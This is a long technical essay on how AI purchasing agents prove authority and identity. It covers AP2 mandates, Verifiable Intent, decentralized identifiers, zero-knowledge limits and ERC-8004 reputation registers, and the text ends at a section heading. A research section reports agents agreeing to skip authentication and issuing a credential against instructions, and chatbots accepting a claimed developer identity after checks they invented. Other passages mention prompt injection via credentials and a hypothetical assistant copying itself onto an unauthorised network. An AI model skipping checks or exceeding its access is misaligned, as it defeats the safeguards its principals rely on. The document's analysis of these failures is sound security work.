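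5. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to the seller. The seller confirms that the hash matches its latest offer and that the purchase is within the limits in the open checkout mandate. Its payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to the same offer.
6. The processor signs a payment receipt, and the seller signs a checkout receipt.

The bank checks the 50-euro limit in step 4. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a budget rule, which the bank evaluates as

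amount requested + total already spent under this mandate ≤ maximum.

If the agent has bought nothing since Monday, a 40-euro purchase is within the limit. If it spent 15 euros elsewhere on Tuesday, this purchase would bring the total to 55 euros, so the bank refuses. Because the bank keeps the running total, the seller can rely on the token without seeing the budget.

The firm wanted a limit of 50 euros a week, though, and AP2's budget covers the whole life of a mandate. AP2 has a separate rule for weekly recurrence, but it requires payments to be a week apart, so it would block two small purchases on consecutive days. The employee could sign a new 50-euro mandate every Monday, or the firm could ask its bank to put a weekly limit on the card instead.

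The running total is also accurate only if whoever keeps it can see every payment. If the agent could spend under one mandate through two banks, each might count only its own payments. EMVCo, the body that maintains the specifications for chip cards, acknowledges that cumulative budgets may need a shared record that several companies can read and update. It has proposed "Intent Services", where these companies would register a customer's instructions and look them up later. EMVCo asked for comments on the draft proposal by 30 September 2026.

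It is harder to describe in advance what the agent may buy. AP2 defines two limits for this, a list of permitted merchants and a list of permitted items by their identifiers. These work well for shopping at known stores, for example when someone asks an agent to buy a certain pair of shoes once the price falls below 100 dollars. But the firm couldn't have listed a seller it had never heard of. It could presumably leave out both lists and limit only the money, but a seller who isn't sure what the buyer wants can send the purchase back for a person to confirm. An employee would then have to approve a purchase that the agent was supposed to make on its own.

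### What the records settle in a dispute

Suppose the file turns out to be full of invented numbers, the firm complains, and somebody collects the mandates and receipts. Under AP2's rules, that person recomputes the hash of the seller's offer, then checks that both closed mandates refer to it and that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, the records show what the employee approved and what the seller offered.

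This would refute a false claim that the firm never authorised the purchase. It could also show that the bank had accepted a payment above the limit. But somebody still has to examine the file and decide whether its numbers are true. AP2 doesn't cover the procedure for resolving disputes, so the firm would have to use whatever process its bank and card network already offer. That is also the best argument for including them in the transaction, since a bank might get the 40 euros back, which signatures alone can't do.

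Mastercard developed a second system of signed evidence with Google, called Verifiable Intent. The draft of Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) has three layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company that provides the card credentials | A link between the cardholder and a key on their device | About a year |
| 2 | The cardholder's device | The limits and the agent's public key | One to 30 days |
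| 3 | The agent | The final purchase and payment | About five minutes |

If the cardholder approves the final purchase in person, the third layer is unnecessary and the second lasts only about 15 minutes.

Software can enforce the limits on amounts and merchants, but product details such as brand, color and size are only informational, so an agent that orders the wrong size may pass every check. Fourez expects the audit trail to make disputes quick and fair. That seems plausible for disputes over whether somebody authorised a payment, but rather less so for disputes over whether the agent understood what they wanted.

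According to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardises how people define and communicate their consent, and Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify that consent as evidence. The two systems overlap, however, because AP2 also specifies signed records for use in disputes.

### Unfinished standards

Google and Mastercard have given both systems to the FIDO Alliance to develop further. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced the work on 28 April. People from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a group on how users authorise agents, with vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026). Mastercard and Visa employees chair a second group, on payments.

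Neither system is finished. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2 v0.2, the version that introduced purchases with no person present, still has a pre-release number. Verifiable Intent was at v0.1 in April. In September, Shikiar still listed basic functions as future work, including a way for merchants to verify that an agent is acting for an authenticated person.

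The standards may also need different signature schemes. AP2's sample mandates use P-256 and Cloudflare's sample request for Visa's protocol uses Ed25519, and Valsorda distrusts both. The card networks have an advantage here because they can tell every registered agent to change its key by a certain date.

### Companies that refuse agents

All these systems help an agent prove that its user has agreed. The company that runs the website may still refuse.

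On 11 November 2026, United Airlines barred automated third-party agents from booking flights without its prior written permission. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, the ban applies even if the traveler has shared a login and is supervising the agent. It also covers bookings through travel agencies and aggregators, and United's contract allows it to cancel agents' bookings without notice. People may still use AI to research flights as long as it stays off United's website and app. United has not announced any agreement that would authorise a personal booking agent.

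In a statement quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, United warned that sharing account credentials could expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases. Delegation tokens would largely solve the exposure problem, because the agent would never receive the password, and mandates would limit unintended purchases. United also argued that a person has to confirm at check-in that their bags contain nothing prohibited. That is a reason to keep agents out of check-in, but not to stop them from buying tickets.

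United also has a commercial reason for restricting agents. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said "I don't want to create another middleman", according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines worry that AI intermediaries could eventually want payment for bookings, as Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports. The aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt told CBS News that United probably also wants to avoid the cost of a surge in automated flight searches. Authenticating agents with signatures would not resolve these objections, because an authenticated agent is still a middleman.

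Delta has taken a more permissive but still cautious approach. Asianet Newsable's *DAL Stock Heads For Red Week* reports that its chief executive, Ed Bastian, told Bloomberg the airline can recognise agents and answers their fare requests while it studies what they do. Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* quotes his example of a customer named Lisa: "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." A token that names both Lisa and her agent would fill this gap. Southwest lets ChatGPT users search for and compare flights, but they complete the purchase on Southwest's own website.

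Retailers are divided too. *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*, in The Indian Express, reports that Walmart has partnered with Muse, while Amazon blocks it. An Amazon employee is a vice-chair of FIDO's authentication group, so a company can evidently help write the standard for identifying agents and still block them.

So far, these policies cost companies very little. According to Engadget, Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and agents accounted for 500 food orders and four rides, or fewer than two in a million. Airlines might choose differently if agents brought them a tenth of their bookings.

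### Exclusion, surveillance and gaps in coverage

Critics worry that a few companies will decide whose agents may trade. A card network could refuse to register a rival's agent, and a platform that offers its own agent could block everyone else's. Vaughn (2026) objects in *FIDO Alliance Bets That Architecture Can Do What Regulation Hasn’t* that companies are using standards bodies to set the rules before governments do.

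Defenders can reply that anyone may implement AP2, and that its designers meant it to constrain agents without having to trust them, so a seller could accept an unknown agent with a valid mandate. But AP2 also lets merchants deal only with agents they trust, and Mastercard admits only registered ones. A small developer could follow the public specification and still find that no shop will deal with its agent. Putting the protocols under FIDO makes it harder for one company to change them to suit itself, but doesn't affect who gets onto a private register.

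The second objection is that an intermediary sees every purchase. AP2 limits this by giving each party only part of the record. The seller sees what the firm is buying. The bank sees the payee and the amount, which it would see for any card payment, but only a hash of the offer. This is a good answer for the bank, but it doesn't apply to the company that runs the agent, which may see every search and rejected offer as well as the purchases.

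AP2 also lets one company play all five of its roles, and dividing information among the roles then protects nobody. Even a seller that only acts as its own payment processor could see the buyer's spending limit in the payment mandate. By then the seller has signed the price of this file, but it could use the limit to price the next one. EMVCo's proposed Intent Services could add another record of what customers intend to buy, though EMVCo would restrict who can retrieve it.

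The third objection concerns parties that don't share a provider. Birch welcomes the card networks' registers but says they are a solution only for card payments, because they don't give merchants portable, legally recognised proof of who an agent's principal is. Visa says its first specifications apply only to its own network. Agents that hire other agents are another gap, because AP2 postpones specifying how one shopping agent transfers a mandate to another.

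Visa is working with Coinbase to make Visa's own protocol compatible with x402, a way for software to pay over the web, and AP2's published samples include an x402 purchase. Support for x402 would let the firm's agent pay sellers that don't take cards. But the firm might not have the right to dispute those payments, which is much of the reason for involving a card network.

### Who issues the credentials

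These systems already depend on verifiable credentials. AP2 uses them as the format for its mandates and offers two ways to establish that a person approved a mandate. In the "trusted agent provider" model, the company that supplies the agent signs the mandate, and the seller has to trust that company. In the "user credential" model, an outside issuer gives the user a credential in advance, which the user can use to authorise many agents.

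The second model can reduce the number of companies each shop has to assess. With 50 agent providers and 1,000 shops, the first model requires up to 50,000 decisions about whom to trust, while the second requires at most 5,000 if five issuers serve all the users. The second model also lets a new company offer an agent without first persuading every shop to trust it, which partly answers the complaint about exclusion.

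In AP2's example of the second model, the credential identifies a payment card, as does the first layer of Verifiable Intent. Fourez says Mastercard plans to integrate further verifiable credentials over time. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that FIDO and the European project WE BUILD both see verifiable credentials and the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for agent commerce. Banks and card networks thus largely accept that an agent should present signed credentials. They differ from the idea's strongest advocates mainly over who should issue the credentials and whether an agent also has to be on a network's register. A seller's software could check a credential from a company register much as it would check one from a bank, if the seller trusted the register.

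## The case for credentials that agents carry themselves

A company register could confirm that the small firm exists, its bank could confirm what its agent may spend, and an earlier seller could confirm that it pays on time. Advocates of self-sovereign identity want the agent to hold its own identifiers and these signed credentials, and to show each seller only the relevant ones. The seller can then check them without involving a central provider. The word "sovereign" can mislead, because the agent still works for the firm, which can switch it off.

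### Principles written for people

On 26 April 2016, the identity specialist Christopher Allen published an essay arguing that people should control their own online identities. According to a summary on his website, *Allen (2016) The Path to Self-Sovereign Identity*, he divided the history of digital identity into four phases: centralised, federated, user-centric and self-sovereign. The third put users at the centre of identity systems, and Allen wanted the fourth to give them control.

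Allen's ten principles were existence, control, access, transparency, persistence, portability, interoperability, consent, minimalisation (disclosing no more than necessary) and protection. In a post for Blockchain Commons (2026), he writes that they became the foundation of an industry, and that organisations whose interests differ from users' now put the term "self-sovereign" in their venture pitches and regulatory filings. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, adopted DIDs as a standard in 2022 and published version 2.0 of its standard for verifiable credentials in 2025.

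Specialists disagree about whether the principles of self-sovereign identity apply to software. Sovrin, an organisation that promotes this form of identity, applies them to any entity, including a digital one, in its *Principles of SSI*. In *Principles of Self-Sovereign Identity*, Allen (2026) considers that wording a misreading, because people exist before any system records them. He rejects personhood claims for AI agents in his draft revision of the principles, but lists this among the four points he is least sure of.

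Capell (2026), a vice-chair of the UN trade-standards body UN/CEFACT, replied to Allen that the principles are for people but the technology also suits things. A shipment at sea could have a DID, and its bill of lading, the document that gives its holder a claim to the goods, could be a verifiable credential. Merchants need to be able to sell that document during the voyage, but no system should allow people to be sold, so a rule that protects a person's identity may be wrong for a shipment's.

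A purchasing agent is more like the shipment. The firm may copy, sell or delete it, and the control that matters is that of the person it works for. Allen seems to agree, arguing in a second post for Blockchain Commons that agents act too fast for anyone to approve each action, so people should approve the scope and limits instead. He borrows from the law of agency, under which an agent owes its principal good faith and reasonable care. He has also suggested standard fields for recording who delegated what to an agent. These records resemble mandates, in that they would show what the agent ought to do for the firm but can't ensure that the agent does it.

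### Why an agent would carry its own credentials

The main argument is that strangers often have no provider in common. To check a credential that the buyer's agent carries, the seller's agent needs the public keys of that agent and of the credential's issuer, and a reason to believe the issuer. It doesn't need an account with the buyer's bank or login company.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, consider the alternative of giving each agent something like an email address. They object that this requires a registrar everybody trusts, while agents run on platforms that don't trust each other, and people copy and retire them at machine speed. The lack of a common registrar is the better objection. Speed is a weak one, since companies can create email addresses automatically too.

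An agent with a DID can also replace its keys without asking an issuer, whereas a website that changes its key needs a new certificate from a certificate authority. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping each agent's public keys on a shared ledger, where the agent can update them itself. The identifier stays the same, so credentials that name it remain usable.

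This would help agents move to post-quantum signatures, but only if they move in time. The agent authorises the update with its old key, so an attacker who could compute that key could publish a replacement first. Issuers would also have to change their own keys and re-sign the credentials they had issued.

The third attraction is portability. If the firm moves its agent to another cloud company, it can take the keys and credentials along, provided that the software there can read them. Developers are still working on that, and with several efforts under way at once, a stranger's software may not yet be able to read an agent's credentials. *AI Identity* describes a commercial product from Indicio that issues credentials directly to agents, and a specification called MCP-I that brings them to agents using the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect language models to tools. A draft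 identifier format for agents, did:trail, distinguishes between organisations, agents and identities that nobody else has vouched for.

Finally, the agent can disclose less. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), an agent could prove its principal's accreditation or jurisdiction without revealing other personal information. The public record of a DID also contains keys and contact points but no name. Sellers that share records could still recognise the same DID in each purchase. The firm could prevent this by using a different DID with every seller, but its agent would then start with no history at each one.

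### How agents from two organisations check each other

The protocol by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues gives each organisation an orchestrator, a program that starts its agents, and an issuing agent that hands out credentials. Both organisations rely on the same ledger. An agent goes through four steps:

1. The orchestrator deploys the agent, which has its own DID and a digital wallet for its private key. The orchestrator also signs a basic credential, which says little more than that the holder is one of the organisation's agents.
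2. The new agent contacts the issuing agent, and they authenticate each other. The new agent presents its basic credential, and the issuing agent presents a richer one that it received at deployment.
3. The issuing agent signs a richer credential for the new agent, stating for example its role or what it may buy. The new agent stores this in its wallet.
4. When the new agent meets an agent from the other organisation, each presents a richer credential and proves that it controls the DID named there. Each looks up the other agent's and the issuer's public keys on the ledger, checks both signatures, and decides whether it trusts that issuer for this kind of claim.

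The basic credential is useless outside the organisation, because the orchestrator shares its public key only with its own agents. Inside the organisation, it stops a stranger from asking the issuing agent for a richer credential. The cross-organisation check works in both directions, so the firm's agent also learns something about the seller, perhaps that a company register lists it.

Credentials in this protocol may contain ordinary prose, pictures or sound, since a language model can interpret them. For example, a previous buyer could write that the seller had corrected two errors within a day, even if there were no standard field for corrections. But the model would have to judge how much to rely on the statement, and a dishonest issuer could use the text for prompt injection.

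### Proving 40 euros without revealing 50

The firm would prefer to hide its 50-euro limit from the seller, who could use it to set the price of the next file. In the prototype by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, the agent can choose which credentials to show, but it can't hide a number within one because the issuer's signature covers the whole credential.

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the number. Suppose the firm's bank signs a credential that contains the limit L, the agent's DID and an expiry date. The seller asks 40 euros. The agent then proves that it knows a limit L and a signature for which

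verify(bank's public key, [L, DID, expiry date], signature) = valid, and L − 40 ≥ 0.

One common method proves the inequality with binary digits. The agent shows that

L − 40 = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 512b₉,

where every b is either 0 or 1. No negative number has this form, so L must be at least 40. Here the difference is 10, or 8 + 2, which makes b₁ and b₃ equal to 1 and the rest 0. The seller's software can check that such digits exist without seeing any of them.

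A persistent seller could still find the limit by asking for proofs at 45, 50 and 51 euros and noting which one the agent can't produce. The agent should therefore produce a proof only for the price in a signed offer.

The proof also doesn't account for what the agent has already spent. The firm could fix this with its own issuing agent, which would track total spending and sign a credential for this one purchase of 40 euros. If the credential contained a hash of the seller's offer, the agent couldn't use it for a second purchase elsewhere. The credential wouldn't include the 50-euro limit, so the agent wouldn't need a zero-knowledge proof.

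For a small firm this is probably the better solution. The issuing agent has to be running whenever the firm buys something, but it belongs to the firm, so the buyer and seller still don't need a shared provider. The seller needs evidence that the issuing agent represents a real company, such as a credential from a company register that names its DID. The seller also still has to be paid, since a company can authorise a purchase it can't afford.

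### What happened when language models ran the protocol

To test the protocol, Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues built two organisations with two agents each. They used the LangChain toolkit for one pair and AutoGen for the other, and the two pairs communicated over Google's A2A protocol. The DIDs were on a public test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia.

Ordinary software created and checked the signatures, and the language models did everything else. Each model had written instructions listing the steps in order, and it had to pass every credential to the right tool or the other agent at the right moment. The researchers chose this design partly because a model can interpret free-text claims and adapt the procedure to the situation.

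The paper mentions five OpenAI models but names four: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller "mini" version of each. The researchers ran the in-house process, in which a new agent obtains its richer credential, 100 times per model with each toolkit. They ran the cross-organisation check 10 times per model.

Completion rates varied widely. GPT-4.1 succeeded in nearly all runs of the AutoGen process and the cross-organisation check, but its completion rate in the LangChain process was low, even though the instructions were almost the same. One cause was how each toolkit gave the models access to the signing software. Some agents requested data they had already received. Others authenticated each other and then waited indefinitely instead of going on to the credential. The cross-organisation result is also limited evidence of reliability, because even ten successes in ten runs would be compatible with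 a true failure rate of about one in four.

In several cases, a model left out a required field or misspelled an attribute while passing on a credential, so the signature no longer matched. These mistakes are fairly safe because the other side rejects the credential, and the worst result is a lost sale.

One run failed in a more dangerous way. An agent failed to authenticate itself during the in-house process, and the two agents agreed that authentication in one direction was enough. The issuing agent then issued the credential, against its written instructions. Stronger signatures wouldn't have prevented this, because the agents skipped the check.

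This happened once in at least 800 in-house runs, but nobody in the experiment was trying to cause it. An attacker could propose the shortcut in every conversation, with a plausible excuse each time, and would need to succeed only once to obtain a genuine credential.

Using language models in this way was also slow. Ledger lookups and the signing software together took less than 1% of the time, and nearly all the rest was spent waiting for the models. Each credential passed through a model several times as a long block of text, which added to the cost.

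Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move the routing of credentials into deterministic code. The model would still start conversations, decide whether privacy rules allow the agent to share a credential, and interpret the claims in the credentials it receives. They caution that their results depend heavily on their implementation and don't show that language models can never run such procedures. The change would prevent altered credentials, and also skipped checks if the code refuses to continue without them, but a persuasive false claim could still convince the model.

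Some newer models have done better on a related test. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told five chatbots that the user had helped to develop them. All five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each to write ten questions that only a real developer could answer, and to judge the answers. Claude refused, saying it couldn't check the answers against anything. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that knowledge doesn't prove identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and the older Llama 3.2 all accepted the user as a developer, although the answers came from public information and general engineering knowledge.

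The test had no DIDs or signatures and gives one outcome per model, so it can't show how often current models would skip a step in the 2025 protocol. It does show that some recent models will replace a proper check with one they made up. The damage was limited because Qwen and Mistral said that the supposed developer had gained no new permissions. Abbas and Xu recommend that a component outside the model establish identity and that nothing in the conversation be able to change it. Google's AP2 is based on the same principle.

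### Checking an agent whose state changes

A valid credential can be out of date. After an issuer tests the seller's agent, the agent may lose access to its database, or a restart may erase its record of the negotiation. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds checks for such changes when two agents meet.

The system gives each agent two pairs of keys. The agent signs everyday messages with an operational key. Its controller, the party that set up its identity, uses an administrative key to change the DID's public record. If a thief steals the operational key, the controller can replace it, and the thief can't take over the DID. This suits an agent with a responsible principal, as long as the principal keeps the administrative key away from the agent.

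Before issuing a credential, the issuer confirms who controls the agent, tries the tools it claims to have and measures its performance on standard tests. The issuer also asks the agent to write text and checks it for a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies which model wrote the text. The credential might state that the agent scored 0.785 on AgentBench, a set of tasks for AI agents.

When two agents meet, ordinary code handles the fresh challenge and checks the credentials, which avoids the skipped step in the 2025 experiment. Two further checks follow:

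- The readiness probe is a small task with a deadline. In the experiments, the agent had to summarise a passage, look up the time and compute a hash of the passage. A correct and prompt answer shows that the agent is online, can follow instructions and can use its tools.
- The context check compares the two agents' records of their conversation. Each computes a hash of its record, and the agent under examination signs its own. If the hashes differ, one side has lost or changed something.

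A dishonest agent could probably pass both checks. It could forward the probe to a more capable agent and sign the answer. It could also keep a perfect copy of the conversation while following private instructions to cheat, because the hash covers only what both sides have seen. The checks are better at detecting faults than bad intentions. Xu and colleagues' security proof is consistent with this, since it defines readiness by what an outsider can observe.

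The delay and the fee would be acceptable for a 40-euro purchase. In tests with Qwen models on an Ethereum test network, a full check took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran it or 50 pairs ran it at once. Registering a DID took another 15 seconds and would have cost about 88 US cents on the main network at average prices for the year to November 2025.

Registering every agent makes less sense when agents are short-lived. The model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026). Registering each of them would cost about 88 dollars, more than the data set itself. The firm would do better to register one agent and make it responsible for its sub-agents, or to use DIDs that don't need a blockchain. The Agent Network Protocol, for example, keeps DIDs on ordinary web servers, although whoever runs the server can change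 the record.

### What the identifier refers to

If a firm copies its agent to a second server and later replaces the language model, it isn't obvious which of the resulting programs the agent's decentralized identifier (DID) would identify.

If the firm copies the agent's private key as well, each copy could present the 50-euro credential and spend 40 euros, unless a bank keeps the running total. If the second copy gets its own key and DID, sellers can tell the two apart, but the copy needs new credentials because the old ones don't name its DID.

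Replacing the model causes the opposite problem. The DID and its credentials stay the same, but the program behind them may behave quite differently. AgentDID tests the model only before it issues a credential, so a score of 0.785 could describe a model that the firm no longer uses.

Ramil and colleagues try to deal with both cases by recording four kinds of information: a hash of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), measurements of its behaviour, its DID, and the person who owns it and has delegated authority to it. Two copies from the same release have the same model hash but different DIDs. A stranger can't recompute the hash of a running model without access to its weights, so the system watches for changes in behaviour instead. It raises an alarm if, for any measurement,

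|observed value − usual value| > tolerance.

In one worked example, an agent usually answers in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the response time rises to 280 milliseconds, the 80-millisecond increase triggers an alarm, and the owner withdraws the agent's authority to trade. An increase of 30 milliseconds would not have triggered the alarm. Slow networks can cause false alarms, and the check does not detect a dishonest model that runs at the same speed.

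Ramil and colleagues prove that their system detects a replaced model, assuming the replacement changes some measurement by more than the tolerance. They acknowledge this assumption and suggest tracking more kinds of behaviour. They report no experiment, so nobody knows how many real replacements the system would catch.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) takes another approach, making an agent's identifier a hash of a document that describes its model and tools and how to verify them. If a firm declares a new model for its agent, the identifier changes, so the old agent's reputation doesn't pass to the new one unnoticed. But every small upgrade also creates a new identifier with no reputation, and identical copies share one identifier.

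*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) ties an agent's key to its weights. Its scheme derives the weights from the key, publishes a hash of them on a blockchain at the start, and checks them again at every change of state. The firm's agent could hardly work this way if it runs on a rented commercial language model, because that model's weights come from training and serve many other customers.

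| What the identifier depends on | After copying the agent | After replacing its model |
|---|---|---|
| A key, as with an ordinary DID | Shared if the key was copied, otherwise new | Stays the same |
| The declared model and tools | Shared by identical copies | Changes |
| A key and weights derived from it | Shared if both were copied | The check fails |

No single kind of identifier suits every purpose. A buyer who relies on test results wants the identifier to change when the model does, but that change would make it harder for a seller to recognise a returning customer.

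Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an agent's actions to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting entity with coherent goals. They imagine a household assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself and works with several other companies' models to improve the internet connection. Some of these programs end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. To find out who was responsible, investigators would need thin identity to trace the programs to the people who ran them. Penalising the AI system itself under the law would require thick identity, as well as a decision about whether the assistant and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen.

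For the 40-euro purchase, thin identity is mostly enough. The seller wants to know that the firm authorised the order and will pay, and any copy of the firm's agent can place it. A DID works like the name of a purchasing department, which stays the same when the staff change. From the DID's past record, a seller can learn something about how the firm runs its agents, but less about the model the firm uses today.

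That reading fails if the firm sells the key. A new owner could take over a DID with a record of hundreds of honest sales and use that record to cheat. Allen's draft revision would prohibit trade in people's identity tokens, but companies have legitimate reasons to transfer an agent with a business. A buyer should therefore ask for a recent credential naming the current owner, and the issuer has to notice when the owner changes.

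Credentials are also weak evidence of past conduct because the agent chooses which ones to show. The data-set seller could present nine valid signed references from satisfied customers and leave out a complaint from a tenth, who received invented numbers. To see the complaint, buyers need a record that the seller can't edit, which public registers such as ERC-8004 are meant to provide.

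## Public registers, ratings and deposits, and how they have worked so far

If a public register held the tenth customer's complaint, the data-set seller couldn't leave it out. Online marketplaces already publish ratings that sellers can't edit, but the marketplace's owner decides who may join, which ratings stay up, and whether a seller who leaves can take its record with it. Supporters of open registers want a register that any agent can join and no company runs.

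Such a register would help sellers that nobody else will vouch for. When a payment processor signs up a merchant, it takes on some of the merchant's risk. a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems* points out that this risk is hard to assess if the seller is just a server with a price list and has no website or legal entity. Since a16z crypto invests in blockchain companies, it has an interest in the argument, but the problem is real. On an open register, this seller could start today and build up a record, or put down a deposit if it has no record yet.

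Supporters also distrust the owners of private ratings. The software company Ethernal argues that a platform that owns the ratings controls who gets hired. It could hide complaints about its own agents or shut out a competitor's. On a blockchain, nobody can quietly erase a complaint, and every buyer can read the same entries.

ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, is the most widely used attempt at such a register. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote it, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*, and more than 50 organisations contribute to it. De Rossi and colleagues want checks to be stricter when more is at stake, so that a medical diagnosis is checked more strictly than a pizza order.

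### Registering, rating and checking a seller

ERC-8004 has separate registers for identity, reputation and validation. Each is a program on a blockchain that anyone can use for a small fee.

The identity register gives the seller's agent a number and a token, and the agent's owner keeps the token in a blockchain wallet. The token links to a registration file that describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's record goes with it. Unlike the sale of a private key, this transfer is visible in the register.

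After the purchase, the firm's agent can rate the seller in the reputation register. A rating consists of a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. The program rejects ratings from the rated agent's owner and operators. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but it stays in the register, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating, and the seller might use one to show that it refunded the money.

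The first draft by De Rossi and colleagues, from August 2025, allowed ratings only from reviewers the seller had authorised. This would have stopped strangers from giving bad ratings to a seller they had never dealt with, though a dishonest seller could still have authorised fake customers of its own. The version now in use has no such rule.

The validation register is for independent checks of an agent's work. The seller could ask a validator to examine the file before the sale, and the validator would publish its verdict where the firm's agent could read it. This register would probably be the most useful one for a 40-euro file that may be full of invented numbers.

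### Paying with x402

ERC-8004 doesn't handle payments. Its supporters usually combine it with x402, a payment method that Coinbase introduced in May 2025 and named after a web error code, 402, "Payment Required". The data-set purchase would work like this:

1. The firm's agent asks the seller's server for the file.
2. The server answers with code 402, the price and the wallet to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation that names the payer, the recipient and the amount. It also contains an expiry time and a single-use number. The agent sends it with a second request for the file.
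4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits the payment to the blockchain, normally in USDC, a digital token that follows the US dollar.
5. The server sends the file.

The agent doesn't need a card or an account with the seller. But the seller gets the money within moments, and no bank can reverse the payment if the numbers turn out to be invented. The firm could leave a bad rating to warn the next buyer, but that wouldn't get the 40 euros back.

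Some sellers use escrow instead. Under the Agent Commerce Protocol, a shared program on the blockchain holds the buyer's money during the job. It pays the seller, minus fees, when the work is done, or refunds the buyer if the job fails or the deadline passes. This protects the buyer better, but somebody has to decide whether an unsatisfactory file counts as a failure.

Most x402 payments are tiny. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* gives September 2026 figures of 66.3 million payments in 90 days and, in the busiest week of the year, 8.7 million payments worth about $368,000 in total. Payments that week averaged about four cents, so the data set would cost about a thousand times as much as the average purchase. Some of the volume is wash trading, in which a party trades with itself. a16z crypto excludes this and estimates x402 volume at about $1.6 million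 a month, compared with a widely reported $24 million.

Allen and colleagues see promise in low fees and in payment systems that don't require a human owner, but they want supporters to show with numbers that agents benefit more than they would from centralised alternatives. That seems plausible for payments of four cents, but it is harder to see what would make up for losing the right to dispute a payment of 40 euros.

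### What the registers contained by May 2026

The fullest study of ERC-8004 is *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong of Imperial College London and colleagues. It covers the three blockchains with the most registrations and ratings: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base (a cheaper network built on Ethereum). ERC-8004 launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on the other two a few days later. The researchers collected every registration and rating from then until 13 May. They also opened the linked files, recorded the fees and looked for matching x402 payments. The registers held 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

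| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as probable false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

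Only about 12,000 of the registered agents had a valid file that listed an address for reaching them. The study's summary calls these addresses live, but the researchers didn't test them. ASPERN, which sells data about trade between agents, contacted 2,579 servers that agents had listed, and 683 answered. Many agents can share a server, so this doesn't give the share of agents that work, but it suggests that fewer than 12,000 do.

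An empty registration isn't necessarily a fraud, because a platform may reserve identities before its customers need them. One platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate owners. Many of the other empty registrations were mass-produced. The same description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent", appears on 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain.

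### How the researchers found false reviewers

A new blockchain wallet can't pay fees until somebody sends it coins. For each reviewer, the researchers traced who had sent the first coins, who had first funded that sender, and so on. If two reviewers' funding led back to the same wallet, the researchers treated both reviewers as part of one coordinated group. They applied the rule across all three blockchains, so it would also link two reviewers if the same person had funded one on Ethereum and the other on Base.

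This method could flag honest reviewers. Cryptocurrency exchanges send many customers' withdrawals from the same few wallets, so two strangers who bought coins at the same exchange may share a first funder. The study doesn't mention excluding exchange wallets. A platform that pays its users' first fees would also look like the organiser of a fraud.

The rule could also miss dishonest ones. A cheat could fund each wallet from a different exchange account, or use a program on the blockchain to fund them, because the rule ignores funding by programs. On Base, one operator used such a program to fund 80 reviewer wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then did nothing more. The researchers found this group only when they examined program-funded wallets separately.

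The percentages are therefore rough, but the largest groups' behaviour is unlikely to be wholly innocent. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three quarters of the network's total. Almost three quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they posted 6,295 ratings in a single 24-hour period.

However, automated ratings don't always raise agents' scores. For agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the researchers compared scores with and without the flagged ratings. On Ethereum, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points, as one would expect if sellers were praising themselves. Removing them raised the score by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base. Bots may have been filling those registers for some other reason, perhaps to make a platform look busy, but buyers can't rely on the scores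 in either case.

### Four conditions that the scores failed

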